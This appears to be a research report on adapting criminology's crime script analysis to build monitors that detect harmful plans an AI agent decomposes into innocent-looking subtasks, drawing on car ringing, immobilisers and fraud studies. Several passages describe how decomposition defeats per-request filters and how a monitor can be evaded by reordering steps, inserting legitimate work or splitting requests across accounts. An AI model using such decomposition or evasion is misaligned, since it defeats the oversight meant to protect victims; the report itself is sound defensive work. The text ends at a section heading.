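# Using Crime Script Analysis to Detect Harmful Plans That an AI Agent Splits into Harmless-Looking Subtasks

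## What a crime script is and what a monitor of an AI agent sees

Crime script analysis is a method from criminology for describing how people commit a particular kind of offence. An analyst writes a crime script, which lists the stages of the offence in order and the people, tools and places each stage needs. Police officers and designers of security measures then search the script for stages at which they could stop the offence. The method dates from 1994, and its central idea comes from artificial intelligence research of the 1970s.

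Crime script analysis could help address a gap in how companies guard today's AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a web search or an email account, and the tool's output joins the conversation for the next turn. People give agents whole jobs, which the agents work through as a series of subtasks, doing some themselves and passing others to further agents or to people. If somebody divides a harmful job finely enough, each subtask looks acceptable on its own, and a filter that checks one request at a time lets them all pass.

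Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim, though no single one of them could. In their definition, the user divides the task. An agent that makes its own plan can produce a similar list, so this report uses the wider term "decomposed plan" for any harmful plan split into harmless-looking subtasks, no matter who split it.

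Nobody appears to have published a test of whether crime scripts can help catch harmful plans that AI agents split into subtasks. The case for trying must therefore rest on the method's results with human offences and on experiments with other kinds of monitor.

### Five requests and one monitor

Suppose a user asks an office agent to do five things over one afternoon: collect the names and addresses of a firm's accounts staff from public web pages, write a short notice asking staff to confirm their account details before a system change, set up a web form for the replies, send the notice, and put the replies in a spreadsheet. These requests could be part of a password theft or a contractor's routine work before a software migration. The contractor's work is the theft's benign counterpart, meaning a legitimate activity whose steps closely resemble those of a harmful plan. The two differ in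 whether the firm hired the sender and who will use the spreadsheet, and none of the five requests includes either fact.

A task graph shows how the requests are connected. Each subtask is a node, and a link runs from one subtask to any other that uses its output. The list of names and the notice are both inputs to the sending step, and the form is an input to the spreadsheet. A filter that checks each request separately receives the five nodes without the links. Anyone who wants the graph has to reconstruct it from the agent's log, or trace, which in the formal model of Pramod and colleagues is a flat sequence of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and some content.

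A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks harmful. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by which part of the trace it reads, at which points it runs, and how it turns what it has read into a suspicion score. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag when the score is at or above it. In these terms, the one-request filter is a monitor that reads only one request at a time. Giving it the whole trace would let it read the evidence that the subtasks are connected, but whether it then connects them has to be tested. The monitors they study read only messages and tool calls, not the model's internal activity.

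A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If ten afternoons like the one above were thefts and the monitor flagged eight, its recall would be 80%. If a thousand others were honest migrations and it flagged forty, its false-positive rate would be 4%. Neither figure is enough on its own, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. A company can tolerate interruptions to only a small fraction of honest work, so Pramod and colleagues cap the false-positive rate at 10% and measure a monitor's recall under that limit.

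The timing of a flag also matters. In one of their traces, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes the theft at message 68 by mailing out the stolen data. At message 1 a monitor would have no evidence for a flag, and by message 71 the data would already be gone. The useful period for flagging is what they call the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it accomplishes the overall goal.

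### From restaurants to robberies

The idea of a script came from research on how a computer could understand stories that leave most things out. A reader who learns that a man went into a restaurant, ordered a steak and left a large tip will assume, without being told, that he ate the steak. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) proposed that people carry stored sequences for everyday situations, called scripts, and described a program, SAM, that used them to understand stories. In the restaurant script, for example, a customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. For unfamiliar situations, the paper proposed a separate concept, the plan, which draws on general knowledge about goals and means.

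In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea of a script to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He was writing for situational crime prevention, a school of thought that tries to change the circumstances of an offence rather than the offender's character. Its practitioners fit steering locks, improve street lighting and redesign entrances so that a crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings in less. Later versions also aim to reduce provocation and remove excuses. Cornish points out an advantage of this approach, which is that nobody has to identify the offenders first because the measures constrain everyone.

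Designing measures to prevent a crime requires detailed knowledge of how people carry it out, and in 1994 that knowledge was patchy. Designers had good information about some stages, such as the choice of a target, and concentrated their measures there. Cornish wanted a framework that would make an analyst ask about every stage, including the dull ones before and after the act. He also thought it would correct the common mistake of seeing many crimes as impulsive. He argued that they look impulsive because practice has made them routine and because their early stages are hard to distinguish from the rest of the offender's day.

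### The nine scenes

A scene is a stage of a crime script, defined by the sub-goal that the offender achieves in it. Each scene has a cast (offenders, victims, bystanders), props and a location. Cornish recommended starting from the universal script, a template of nine scenes that two psychologists had worked out for everyday activities.

Preparation is whatever the offender does beforehand, and entry is going into the setting. The precondition is the waiting or positioning that has to come before anything else, and the instrumental precondition is usually choosing a target. Instrumental initiation is approaching the target, instrumental actualisation is getting past whatever protects it, and doing is the main act. In the postcondition the offender deals with the immediate aftermath, and exit is leaving the setting. *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Hashem Dehghanniri's doctoral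 thesis at University College London, gives a nine-line script for joyriders stealing a car, in which the offender gathers tools, enters a parking lot, loiters, selects a vehicle, approaches it, breaks in, takes it, reverses out of the bay and leaves the lot.

The purpose of dividing a crime into scenes is to identify measures that could prevent it at each one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, part of a guide for crime analysts, lists such measures for the same joyriding script, using slightly broader stages. Its entries, matched to the nine scenes, are as follows.

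| Scene | What the joyrider does | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gathers tools, chooses a partner | Controls on the sale of equipment such as duplicate keys |
| Entry | Enters the parking lot | Barriers, attendants, few entrances |
| Precondition | Loiters without drawing notice | Cameras, regular patrols |
| Instrumental precondition | Rejects alarmed cars, picks a suitable one | Visible protection on tempting vehicles |
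| Instrumental initiation, instrumental actualisation, doing | Approaches, breaks in, starts the car | Cameras, a lot that passers-by can see into, alarms, immobilisers |
| Postcondition, exit | Reverses out, leaves the lot | Attendants or exit barriers |
| Aftermath, beyond the nine scenes | Joyrides, then abandons the car | Vehicle tracking, a watch on dumping sites |

Analysts search such a table for pinch points, which are scenes where they can intervene and that the offender cannot easily avoid. The exit of a lot with a single gate is a good candidate, but the sale of tools is not, because a thief who cannot buy a tool in one shop can borrow it or try another shop.

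The upper rows are relevant to decomposed plans because they describe things many honest people do, such as owning tools, driving into parking lots and hanging about in them. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) notes that scripts routinely mix lawful actions with unlawful ones. Someone who watched only the first three scenes of this script could have taken the offender for a man waiting for a friend. The office agent's five requests present the same difficulty, because each step looks innocent even though the whole sequence does not.

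### How general a script should be

Scripts come at several levels of generality. The most specific is the track, which describes one way of carrying out an offence, such as a mugging on the subway. Cornish places the script proper (robbery from the person) above it, followed by the protoscript (robbery), the metascript (theft of property) and, at the top, the universal script. A track fixes one method for each scene. Most scenes allow several methods, so one script can have a great many tracks.

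Cornish advised analysts to start with a single real case and generalise slowly. He warned that even among joyriders, a difference in the type of car they target may change both the method of theft and the right countermeasure. The builder of a monitor would also have to decide how general to make a script. A script as general as "get in, take something, leave" would flag couriers as well as burglars, while a track detailed enough to fit only one gang's habits would miss the next gang.

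The number nine is also somewhat arbitrary. *From storytelling to scripting* (Borrion, Ekblom and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an experiment for which the two psychologists needed ten everyday scripts of equal length, including cashing a cheque and riding a roller coaster. They found an existing seven-stage template too short, so they split one of its stages into three. Cornish conceded that preconditions and instrumental preconditions can be hard to tell apart. Later researchers have described the template as having seven or eight scenes, or have added a tenth, and a popular simplified method uses only four groups: preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity.

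Borrion and colleagues object to that simplification because it sorts actions by when they happen and ignores their purpose. The objection seems right, and it matters more for a monitor than for a human analyst, who can usually infer the purpose from common sense. Their own first principle, that each stage should be a transition between two situations, is more promising. For example, an offender who is outside a house enters and is then inside. An agent's log can show similar changes, such as a tool call that takes the agent from holding no passwords to holding forty.

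### What scripts are made from

Researchers build crime scripts from police files, court records, published material, and interviews with offenders, victims and security staff. For example, *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* (O'Hara, Ko and colleagues, 2020) derives three tracks from 19 New Zealand court transcripts about 18 people who had misused intimate images of a current or former partner. A script based on prosecutions describes only offenders who were caught.

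The best count of published crime scripts comes from a systematic review. In his thesis version, Dehghanniri screened 543 publications from 1994 to 2016, kept 289 that dealt with crime scripts, and found 100 original scripts in 61 of them. Eighty per cent of the 289 appeared in the last eight years of the period. Cyber-fraud was the most common subject, with 20 scripts, followed by other fraud with 14, theft with 13 and terrorism with 12. Only three of the 61 publications relied wholly on data the researchers had collected for the purpose, and eleven gave no information about their data. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021), the journal version, extends the review to 2018. O'Hara and colleagues put its total at 105 scripts, with cybercrime still the largest group. According to Borrion and colleagues, the UK College of Policing has made a training video on the method, and the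 United Nations recommends it against procurement fraud and wildlife crime.

Crime scripts are popular, but in his thesis Dehghanniri found no attempt, in the two decades after 1994, to measure what scripting contributes to prevention. Most of the scripts in the review came from intuition, not from a recognised procedure that another analyst could repeat. To see how much this matters, he had 21 students who were new to scripting watch the same 33-second video of a shop robbery and write a script of it. All the scripts included something on the key stages, but they varied widely in completeness. An analyst who uses an incomplete script for brainstorming can fill the gaps in conversation, but a monitor using the same script can fill them only if its designers give it another source of knowledge about the offence.

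### Designing prevention and recognising an offence

Someone who uses a crime script to redesign a parking lot already knows which offence they want to prevent. The thefts have happened, the files are complete, and there is time to think. Most of the resulting measures work without anyone telling thieves from motorists. An exit barrier stops every car, and an immobiliser prevents anyone without the key from starting the engine. Cameras and patrols are the exceptions in the table, because someone has to look at a loitering man and decide what he is doing.

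A monitor of an AI agent would be in the position of the person behind the camera. It would see part of an unlabelled sequence and would have to identify which script, if any, the sequence belongs to before the harm window closes. Cornish saw that disruption depends on identifying the script correctly, and asked how one knows whether a theft follows the script of a joyrider or that of a thief who exports cars. He explained that this is hard because offenders do several things at once, the preparations for different crimes share their first steps, and days or weeks can pass between steps. An onlooker therefore notices little of what is going on and understands even less. The logs of an agent that handles dozens of jobs for a user would similarly mix steps from many different activities.

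There is also a logical gap. A crime script describes what happens given that a theft is under way, but the monitor needs the probability of a theft given a few of the steps, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that every car thief loiters, that one honest visitor in twenty does too, and that one visitor in a thousand is a thief. Loitering is then twenty times as common among thieves as among honest visitors (a likelihood ratio of 20), but a guard who stopped everyone who loitered would still stop about fifty honest people for each thief. The script covers only how thieves behave, so somebody would have to measure how often honest visitors loiter and how rare thieves are.

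Scripts were first used for recognition, since SAM used them, including the restaurant script, to make sense of text. Recognising a crime from its script would be a similar use, but offenders, unlike restaurant customers, may try to disguise what they are doing. Cornish stresses that offenders work in a hostile environment, often with victims and helpers who do not know what part they are playing, and that they keep changing people, tools and places to get round obstacles. They also learn from countermeasures. Cornish repeats a report that pickpockets stand near posters warning of pickpockets and watch where passengers reach to check their wallets. Similarly, someone who knows that a monitor looks for a particular sequence of steps can reorder them or add legitimate work between them.

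Existing crime scripts may not suit a monitor. In the thesis, Dehghanniri asked three groups to script the same bank card theft, shown on video, after giving each group different information about the script's purpose. The results suggest that people who know the purpose select details that seem relevant to it and leave out others. A scripter thinking about barriers and immobilisers has little reason to record what honest motorists do in the same parking lot, but a monitor's false-positive rate depends on that kind of legitimate behaviour.

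## Stolen cars given new identities: many routes through one script

A joyrider abandons the car after the ride, but a thief who wants to sell it has to deal with an owner who will report it missing and a buyer who will expect papers. Some thieves do this by "ringing", which means giving the stolen car a new identity and selling it as a legitimate used car. Cornish chose ringing to show how many ways offenders can carry out a single script, so it is a good case for asking what a monitor should look for in a plan whose exact steps it has never seen.

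### Five scenes, mostly ordinary work

Cornish's script for ringing has five scenes after the preparation: theft, concealment, disguise (changing whatever would identify the car), marketing (finding a buyer) and disposal (handing the car over for money). Each scene is large enough to need its own script. The theft scene, for example, could contain the whole joyriding sequence up to the moment the car leaves the lot. In complex crimes like this one, different people often perform different scenes.

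Apart from the theft, much of the work resembles the legal trade in used cars and relies on the same businesses. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) followed the export of stolen cars from the UK and the European Union and found that garages, brokers, freight companies, dealers and shipping agents all help move them from theft to resale. A mechanic who resprays a car, a landlord who rents out a garage and a clerk who books a shipping container each see a job with an obvious innocent explanation. Ringing is in effect a decomposed plan that people carry out, and each later job can be done without knowing that the car is stolen, which is the fact that would expose the plan.

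Like the clerk, the buyer may not know that the car is stolen. In Collision Repair's *Consult the Sticker*, Bryan Gast of Équité Association, a Canadian insurance industry body, explains that the authorities seize such a car once they establish that it is stolen, and the buyer does not get their money back.

### Thirty-two routes and five sub-goals

Cornish drew a "script permutator" to show how the scenes combine. It is a row of five cubes, one for each scene, and each face of a cube shows a different method of completing that scene. Turning a cube changes the method for that scene only. Reading along the row from theft to disposal gives one complete route.

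Cornish's drawing has two methods on each of its five cubes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same outcome. He expected the real number of methods to be higher. In general, the number of routes is the product of the number of methods in each scene, while the number of methods to describe is only their sum.

| Methods in each scene | Complete routes | Methods to describe | Sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
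| 2 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 243 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 20 | 5 |

A single new method can therefore add many routes. If a ring with two methods for each of the five scenes finds a third way to steal cars, it has 3 × 16 = 48 routes, sixteen more than before. There are even more routes if each scene contains smaller steps with their own alternatives, as Cornish thought likely. With three steps in each scene and two methods for each step, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 routes.

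*1200 paths and counting* (Blais, Décary-Hétu and Leclerc, 2024) counts the routes through a different crime, firearms trafficking in Quebec. Its script, built from 76 police investigation files covering 1996 to 2020, has six steps, from preparation to exit, with enough alternative actions within them for 1,200 combinations. Even if each file described a different route, a monitor that stored only those routes would miss about 94% of the combinations.

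Many of the 1,200 routes may never occur, however. Cornish compares the permutator to a slot machine, on which not every combination wins. Some methods do not fit together. For example, a ring that ships cars overseas has little use for a local classified advertisement. Other routes need a person or place that the ring does not have. Practice narrows the choice further. Cornish draws on a theory of skill in which steps that people regularly perform together merge into larger units that take little thought to carry out. A thief with a routine that works has good reason to repeat it, so a few tried combinations become the main tracks of the script.

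A list of known sequences could catch a fair amount of ringing at first, because offenders have habits. But once somebody acts on the list, offenders whose usual route no longer works have a reason to try another, and the list is then out of date where it was most useful. This may happen sooner with AI agents than with car thieves, because a human ring needs practice and new contacts to use a new route, whereas an agent can write several versions of a plan in minutes and may never settle into a habit.

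The list of sub-goals is more stable. As the last column of the table shows, it stays at five however many methods the thieves invent. In the office agent example, someone stealing passwords needs to know whom to write to, have a pretext, reach those people, and collect what they send back. They could buy a mailing list instead of searching public web pages, and collect replies by email instead of through a web form. A monitor that stored the original five requests would no longer find a match, but the sub-goals would be the same.

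Sub-goals are stable, but matching them is harder than matching a stored sequence, because deciding that an unfamiliar action achieves a familiar sub-goal takes judgement. The monitor would therefore probably have to be a language model. Broad sub-goals also fit a lot of honest activity, since every used-car dealer looks for buyers and sells cars. Ringing differs because the same stolen car goes through all the scenes. The links in a task graph could capture this by showing whether the output of one suspicious subtask became the input of another.

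A monitor also should not require every sub-goal to be present, or the sub-goals to follow a fixed order. Cornish stresses that offenders add, drop and rearrange the scenes in a script as they gain experience.

### Small changes in Quebec, 1974 to 1992

*Bodyswitching and related adaptations in the resale of stolen vehicles* (Tremblay, Talon and Hurley, 2001) examines what such changes can add up to, using car theft for resale in Quebec between 1974 and 1992. The study counted the stolen vehicles each year that nobody recovered. This is a sensible measure because joyriders usually leave cars where the police can find them, while cars that are given new identities or taken apart tend to stay lost. The evidence of how thieves worked comes from a selection of police investigations into resale networks.

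They attributed a long rise in this kind of theft to offenders' repeated improvements to the script rather than to any single invention. In their account, offenders tinkered with the script, enough suitable people took up each successful change, and the changes together raised the yearly number of unrecovered vehicles. Body-switching, the change named in the paper's title, belongs to the disguise scene. Tremblay (2014), in *"Jockeys and joyriders" revisited*, treats it as another name for retagging, "revinning" or cloning, all terms for giving a stolen vehicle a false identity. He adds that the innovations spread through workplaces in the car trade, and that thefts for resale spread from large cities to smaller ones.

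The argument fits the permutator well, since offenders can combine an improvement in one scene with the methods they already use in the others. Showing that the improvements caused the rise is harder. Police files cover the networks that police chose to investigate, and a case study of one province cannot easily separate the effect of new methods from changes in demand, policing or the number of cars worth stealing. The paper is better evidence that scripts evolve scene by scene than of how much extra crime each change produced.

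If harmful plans for AI agents evolve in the same piecemeal way, a monitor's list of methods would be easier to maintain if it were organised by scene. A new method of disguise would need one new entry under disguise, whereas a list of whole sequences would need a new version of every route that passes through that scene.

Cornish raised the difficulty of telling a joyrider's theft from a professional's, and Tremblay's later paper also has figures that bear on it. In 2002, the thief kept or sold the vehicle for good in 44% of vehicle thefts in Montreal, 24% in Halifax, 9% in Vancouver and 3% in Regina. An identical break-in was therefore about fifteen times as likely to be the start of a permanent theft in Montreal as in Regina. Similarly, whoever sets a monitor's threshold would need to know what people use the agent for.

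### The broker who joins the scenes

A ring whose members each know one job needs someone to bring the jobs together. *Brokerage Qualifications in Ringing Operations* (Morselli and Roy, 2008) studied these brokers by combining a crime script with social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom. Its cases came from Project CERVO, a Canadian task force that monitored exports of stolen luxury vehicles through the Port of Montreal between 1993 and 2005. Police worked with border and insurance agencies, which supplied shipping documents identifying suspect cargo and the people and firms moving it.

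The groups were loose and their members scattered, but Morselli and Roy found that they still depended on brokers. Only these central figures linked the scenes together, and they also added options for carrying out each scene, which helped the operation get round problems.

Network researchers commonly measure brokerage by betweenness centrality. To calculate a person's score, they find the share of shortest paths between each pair of other people that runs through that person, then add up the shares. Suppose a ring has ten specialists, two for each scene, who know only the broker. They form 45 pairs, and every path between them runs through the broker, who scores 45 while everyone else scores zero. If each specialist has one method, the broker can put together any of 32 routes, none of which remains if the broker is removed.

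The result changes if the specialists know one another. Suppose each thief knows one person who can store a car, who knows one person who can disguise it, and so on to the end, with no overlap between the two chains. Removing the broker then cuts the ring from 32 routes to two. The ring loses much of its flexibility but can still sell cars. Morselli and Roy therefore ask analysts to check whether a fragment of a broken network still contains every scene the script needs, which can't be determined from a high centrality score.

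Later work suggests that fragments often do recover. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a study that combined Dutch police intelligence with computer modelling. Arresting key people could split a network, but it tended to regroup into smaller, more organised groups rather than collapse. *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) had used a similar combination of methods. According to the summary in Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), it found that disruption may make a network more efficient in the short term, but repeated disruption gradually makes the network more visible, which gives police new chances to identify the replacements.

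The AI agent most like a broker is one that divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. Its instructions may state the overall aim, which the separate subtasks leave out, so a monitor with limited resources should read them first. Pausing that agent might also work better than arresting a broker, since the agents under it have no contacts or profits of their own to protect, although the user could still start again elsewhere.

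Centrality would only help the monitor decide where to read. A high score is no sign of harm, because the coordinating agent is just as central when a contractor uses it to plan an honest software migration. The broker is also sometimes missing from the graph, as when the user who makes the five requests to the office agent does the coordinating. The links among those requests form two separate pieces, one ending in the sent notice and the other in the spreadsheet. Only the user's purpose connects them, and neither contains the whole theft. To pass Morselli and Roy's test, a monitor would have to group the pieces by user, and someone could defeat even that by spreading the requests over several accounts.

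### Blocking one way of starting a car

The electronic engine immobiliser is an unusually good test of what happens when somebody tries to block a scene, because governments introduced it quickly and researchers could count the thefts. It cuts a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, and was meant to stop hot-wiring, a popular way of starting a car without the key. The European Union adopted a rule in 1995 requiring an immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998.

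van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimate that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who turned to unprotected cars. One theft averted took 34 devices at 50 euros each, or about 1,700 euros.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), an earlier version, describes the method in detail. It used Dutch records of stolen and registered cars from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models. Manufacturers made immobilizers standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so the researchers could compare protected and unprotected cars while adjusting for model, age, year of manufacture and year of theft. Simply comparing old cars with new ones would have mixed up the effect of the immobilizer with the effect of age.

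In that version, cars with a standard immobiliser had a 72% lower risk of theft. Older cars had a 26% higher risk once protected cars of the same model were on the market, though this estimate was imprecise. The working paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46%. The true net effect also depends on how many cars were in each group, and the published paper gives 40%, so 40% is the safer figure to use.

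Thieves were able to move to older cars because they could often tell which cars lacked the device. A Dutch number plate shows a car's approximate age, and some old models never had an immobiliser as standard. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that protection thieves cannot see may also benefit unprotected cars, because it lowers the expected gain from stealing any car. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, so they found no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles.

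Displacement also depends on how many cars have immobilisers. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, describes a British Home Office report that compared countries where immobilisers became standard at different rates. Immobilisers had a limited effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but theft fell sharply once most cars were protected. Monitoring of AI agents may also have a limited effect at first. If one company monitors its agents well and others do not, some of its misusers will move to the others, and that company's own figures will overstate the benefit to everyone else.

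Thieves also changed their methods. Van Ours and Vollaard cite reports that the early immobilisers were close to impossible to overcome. To take a protected car, thieves had to steal the key first, for instance from the owner's home or a jacket in a restaurant, or carry the car away on a truck. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. This took technical knowledge and preparation, which kept out many occasional thieves.

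Keyless cars have given thieves further electronic options. These cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's fob nearby, so a thief can imitate or extend the fob's signal instead of taking the key. Glantz, Williams and Greig report in *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK* that vehicle theft in the UK fell for 20 years before 2013, then rose by 75% in a decade. They say manufacturers are in an expensive "arms race" with criminals who adopt new technology quickly. They also point to export markets and under-resourced police forces, so the 75% does not measure electronic theft alone.

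The immobiliser blocked one method, but thieves had other ways to complete the scene. The permutator shows how many routes remain when a ring loses one method. A ring with two methods in each of five scenes keeps 16 of its 32 routes, and a ring with four methods in each keeps 768 of 1,024. To remove every route, someone has to block every method in a scene that the ring cannot do without. Partial measures can still help, as the Dutch results show. Theft fell by 40% although other routes remained, and those routes took more time, effort and skill. For the same reason, a monitor that caught only the easiest version of a harmful plan could be worth having, although an agent that does the skilled work for the offender would weaken this effect.

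### Checking identities and exports

A thief who gets past the immobiliser still has to turn the car into money. Brown's *Crime prevention design in a vehicle registration system* describes checks that Australia has added since the late 1990s to make the disguise scene harder. Officials ask for proof of identity, search databases, inspect vehicles arriving from other states, and look closely at repaired wrecks that owners want to re-register. These checks test the result of the disguise, so they can work against several methods at once. Brown concludes that they appear to have reduced the opportunities to re-register a stolen car and may have reduced theft for profit. He also notes that thieves can still profit in other ways. For instance, a car broken up for parts never needs a new registration.

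Exporting a stolen car also avoids the national register, but getting the car onto a ship is a bottleneck. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Major Auto Theft Investigation Targets Export Enablers* (2025) describes Project CHICKADEE, in which police and border officers targeted freight forwarding companies as well as the thefts. They recovered 306 stolen vehicles bound for markets such as the Middle East and West Africa.

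A second Canadian project shows why this scene is a promising pinch point. In 2025, investigators noticed that criminal networks were exporting cars obtained through vehicle finance fraud, using stolen or invented personal details, according to Canada's federal police, the RCMP (2026). A detector that looked only for broken windows or defeated immobilisers would have missed these cars. The networks had changed how they carried out the first scene, but they still had to ship the cars. Project NoCargo, which began in June 2025, looked for suspicious exports. FreightWaves' *392 stolen vehicles worth $28M stopped before overseas export, RCMP says* reports that in a year the project stopped 392 vehicles at ports in Halifax, Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver.

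The totals of 306 and 392 include only successes. To calculate recall and the false-positive rate, the police would also need to know how many illegally obtained cars left the country unnoticed and how many honest exporters had their containers held up.

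## Fraud: card purchases, and phone scams detected from their script

Missed frauds are easier to count than the stolen cars that border officers miss, because a cardholder who finds a strange payment on a statement usually complains, and the bank can then take the money back from the retailer. This reversal is called a chargeback, and a retailer that receives one has probably missed a fraud. The count is rough, since some customers dispute purchases they really made. Researchers have also turned a crime script for phone scams into a detector and counted its errors. Two earlier scripts, for card purchases and airline tickets, show why detection is hard.

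### Buying with somebody else's card

Card-not-present fraud is the use of another person's card details to buy something without the seller seeing the card, as in online shopping. Bodker, Connolly and colleagues (2022) wrote a crime script for it in *Card-not-present fraud*. According to industry figures they cite, it made up 85% of the payment fraud transactions detected in Australia in 2019.

They built their script from earlier scripts of related frauds and from reports by retailers and fraud prevention firms. They did not use offenders' own accounts of the crime, because these offenders often live in another country and hide who they are. The script has three stages: preparing, carrying out the fraud and getting away. The table lists the main steps with the measures they propose, and adds whether an honest person might do the same thing.

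| Stage | What the offender does | Innocent reading | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Learns the method on criminal forums | Rare (police and researchers read them too) | Closing forums, though users often move to others |
| Preparation | Hides identity and location | Common | Checking whether the device matches the account details |
| Preparation | Steals or buys card details | None | Better protection of stored data, staff training, quick warnings after a breach |
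| Preparation | Chooses a shop | Common | Displaying security measures and policies clearly |
| Doing it | Picks goods that are easy to resell | Common | Risk profiles for products |
| Doing it | Pays with the stolen details | None, but the payment looks normal | Automatic scoring and manual review |
| Doing it | Sends the goods to another address | Common | Comparing losses across delivery methods |
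| Getting away | Resells the goods online | Common | Cooperation with resale sites |

Only two of the eight steps have no innocent explanation, and the retailer cannot directly recognise either of them. The card details are stolen elsewhere, and at the checkout a stolen number looks like any other valid number. The purchase is a crime because the cardholder did not agree to it, but the order does not show whether the cardholder agreed. Similarly, none of the office agent's five requests showed whether the firm had hired the sender.

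Retailers therefore rely on signs that are more common in fraud. Bodker and colleagues reproduce a list of these signs from the card company Visa. Some describe a single order, such as an unusually large one or one with different billing and delivery addresses. Others connect several orders, such as different cards used for deliveries to the same address. The connecting signs are probably stronger evidence. Somebody who sends one parcel to another address may be buying a present, but it is harder to think of an honest reason to send five orders on five cards to the same flat. A filter that checks each order separately would miss this pattern, just as a filter that checks each subtask separately misses the links in a task graph.

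A real sign of fraud can still be weak evidence on its own. According to figures Bodker and colleagues take from the fraud prevention company Riskified, luxury fashion orders of six or more items were ten times as likely to be fraudulent as orders of one item. If one in a thousand single-item orders were fraudulent, one in a hundred of these large orders would be, and a retailer that refused them all would reject 99 honest orders for each fraudulent one. Larger orders were also not always riskier, as orders of five items were less risky than orders of four.

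Riskified also found that, over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, 75% of the orders flagged as fraudulent by a sample of these merchants were legitimate, three times the usual share. This is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false-positive rate. It can rise because there are more legitimate orders, even if the detector works as before.

Offenders also adjust to what retailers look for. Bodker and colleagues report some evidence that offenders switched from a few large orders of expensive electronics to many small orders of office supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some spread their purchases over several businesses. Each business receives one small, unremarkable order, and only a bank or a service that works for many retailers can connect them. This supports the paper's advice that retailers, banks, police and resale sites share what they know about the whole script.

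### Airline tickets and the people who use them

One person can carry out most of the card script alone, but the trade in fraudulently obtained airline tickets usually involves several people in different roles, some of them honest. *Leaving on a jet plane* (Hutchings, 2018) bases a script of this trade on 13 interviews with people from airlines, the police and related industries, and on 47 discussion threads from an online black market.

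The script has three acts. In the first, someone looks for a cheap ticket for themselves or others. In the second, a middleman obtains the ticket by fraud. In the third, the passenger tries to fly. Some passengers know how the middleman got the ticket, while others bought it from a fake travel agency they thought was real. One police interviewee estimated that only 5% to 10% of the passengers had been deceived. The figure is hard to verify because guilty passengers can tell the same story as innocent ones.

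Hutchings found six methods in the second act. Middlemen had mainly used stolen cards, but as airlines got better at detecting these, the middlemen moved to other methods, including stolen loyalty points and hijacked accounts of businesses and travel agencies. Most fraud detection systems had been designed for card payments, so few caught the newer methods. Car thieves had similarly changed their methods in response to the immobiliser.

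The passenger still had to turn up at the airport, whichever method the middleman used. Police forces have used this requirement to catch passengers in joint operations coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency, and had detained 1,078 people between 2013 and the time of the study. But they could not catch the middlemen there, and prosecutors rarely charged the passengers because it was hard to show what they knew. Police could therefore detect the fraud at the last scene but were unlikely to find the person responsible. The same could happen with AI agents if a monitor catches only the agent or person doing the final subtask, who may know nothing about the plan.

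No organisation saw the whole script. An airline could examine its own bookings closely, while a bank or an outside supplier could see attempts against many businesses. The company that settles payments between American travel agencies and airlines saw bookings across the industry, but only after the end of each day. Offenders had found that booking close to departure worked, and banks could take a long time to confirm that a card payment was unauthorised, so the plane might have left before anyone was sure enough to prevent the harm.

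When airlines are unsure whether a ticket is fraudulent, they can put the payment on hold and ask the passenger to pay another way at the airport, rather than cancel the ticket. Honest customers pay only once, because the first payment does not go through, but someone who bought a fraudulent ticket has to pay twice. A monitor of AI agents could similarly pause a doubtful job and ask for something an honest user can easily supply, such as confirmation from the firm whose staff are about to receive the email.

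Hutchings also says that when someone breaks into a loyalty account, the first thing the airline sees is usually a change of email address. The intruder then spends the points. Honest customers do both, but few are likely to do one straight after the other, so the sequence suggests fraud. Hutchings suggests requiring customers to confirm the new address through their phone, which would stop the sequence at its first step.

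Both studies propose measures without testing a detector, so they don't show how many frauds the measures would catch or how many honest customers they would delay. Hutchings describes the research as exploratory and does not try to quantify the trade.

### Labelling 571 phone calls

In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built and tested a detector for a South Korean phone scam in which the caller pretends to work for the prosecutors' office. The caller says that bank accounts in the victim's name have turned up in a criminal case, and uses a fake recorded interview to find out what accounts and money the victim has. The researchers, two of whom work for the Korean National Police Agency, used transcripts of 571 real calls (48,229 utterances) that police had collected between 2015 and 2019.

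They first separated the scammer's utterances from the victim's. Two professional crime profilers then labelled the utterances that served the fraud with the caller's intent, such as asking whether the victim knows a suspect. Each of these utterances ended up with a single intent. The profilers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

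The resulting list has 44 intents in five groups. The groups are the scenes of the script, and the intents are the smaller steps within them. The caller first confirms the victim's identity and claims a false identity, then introduces the case, implicates the victim in it, prepares the victim for a recorded interview, and conducts the interview.

### Telling a scripted order from chance

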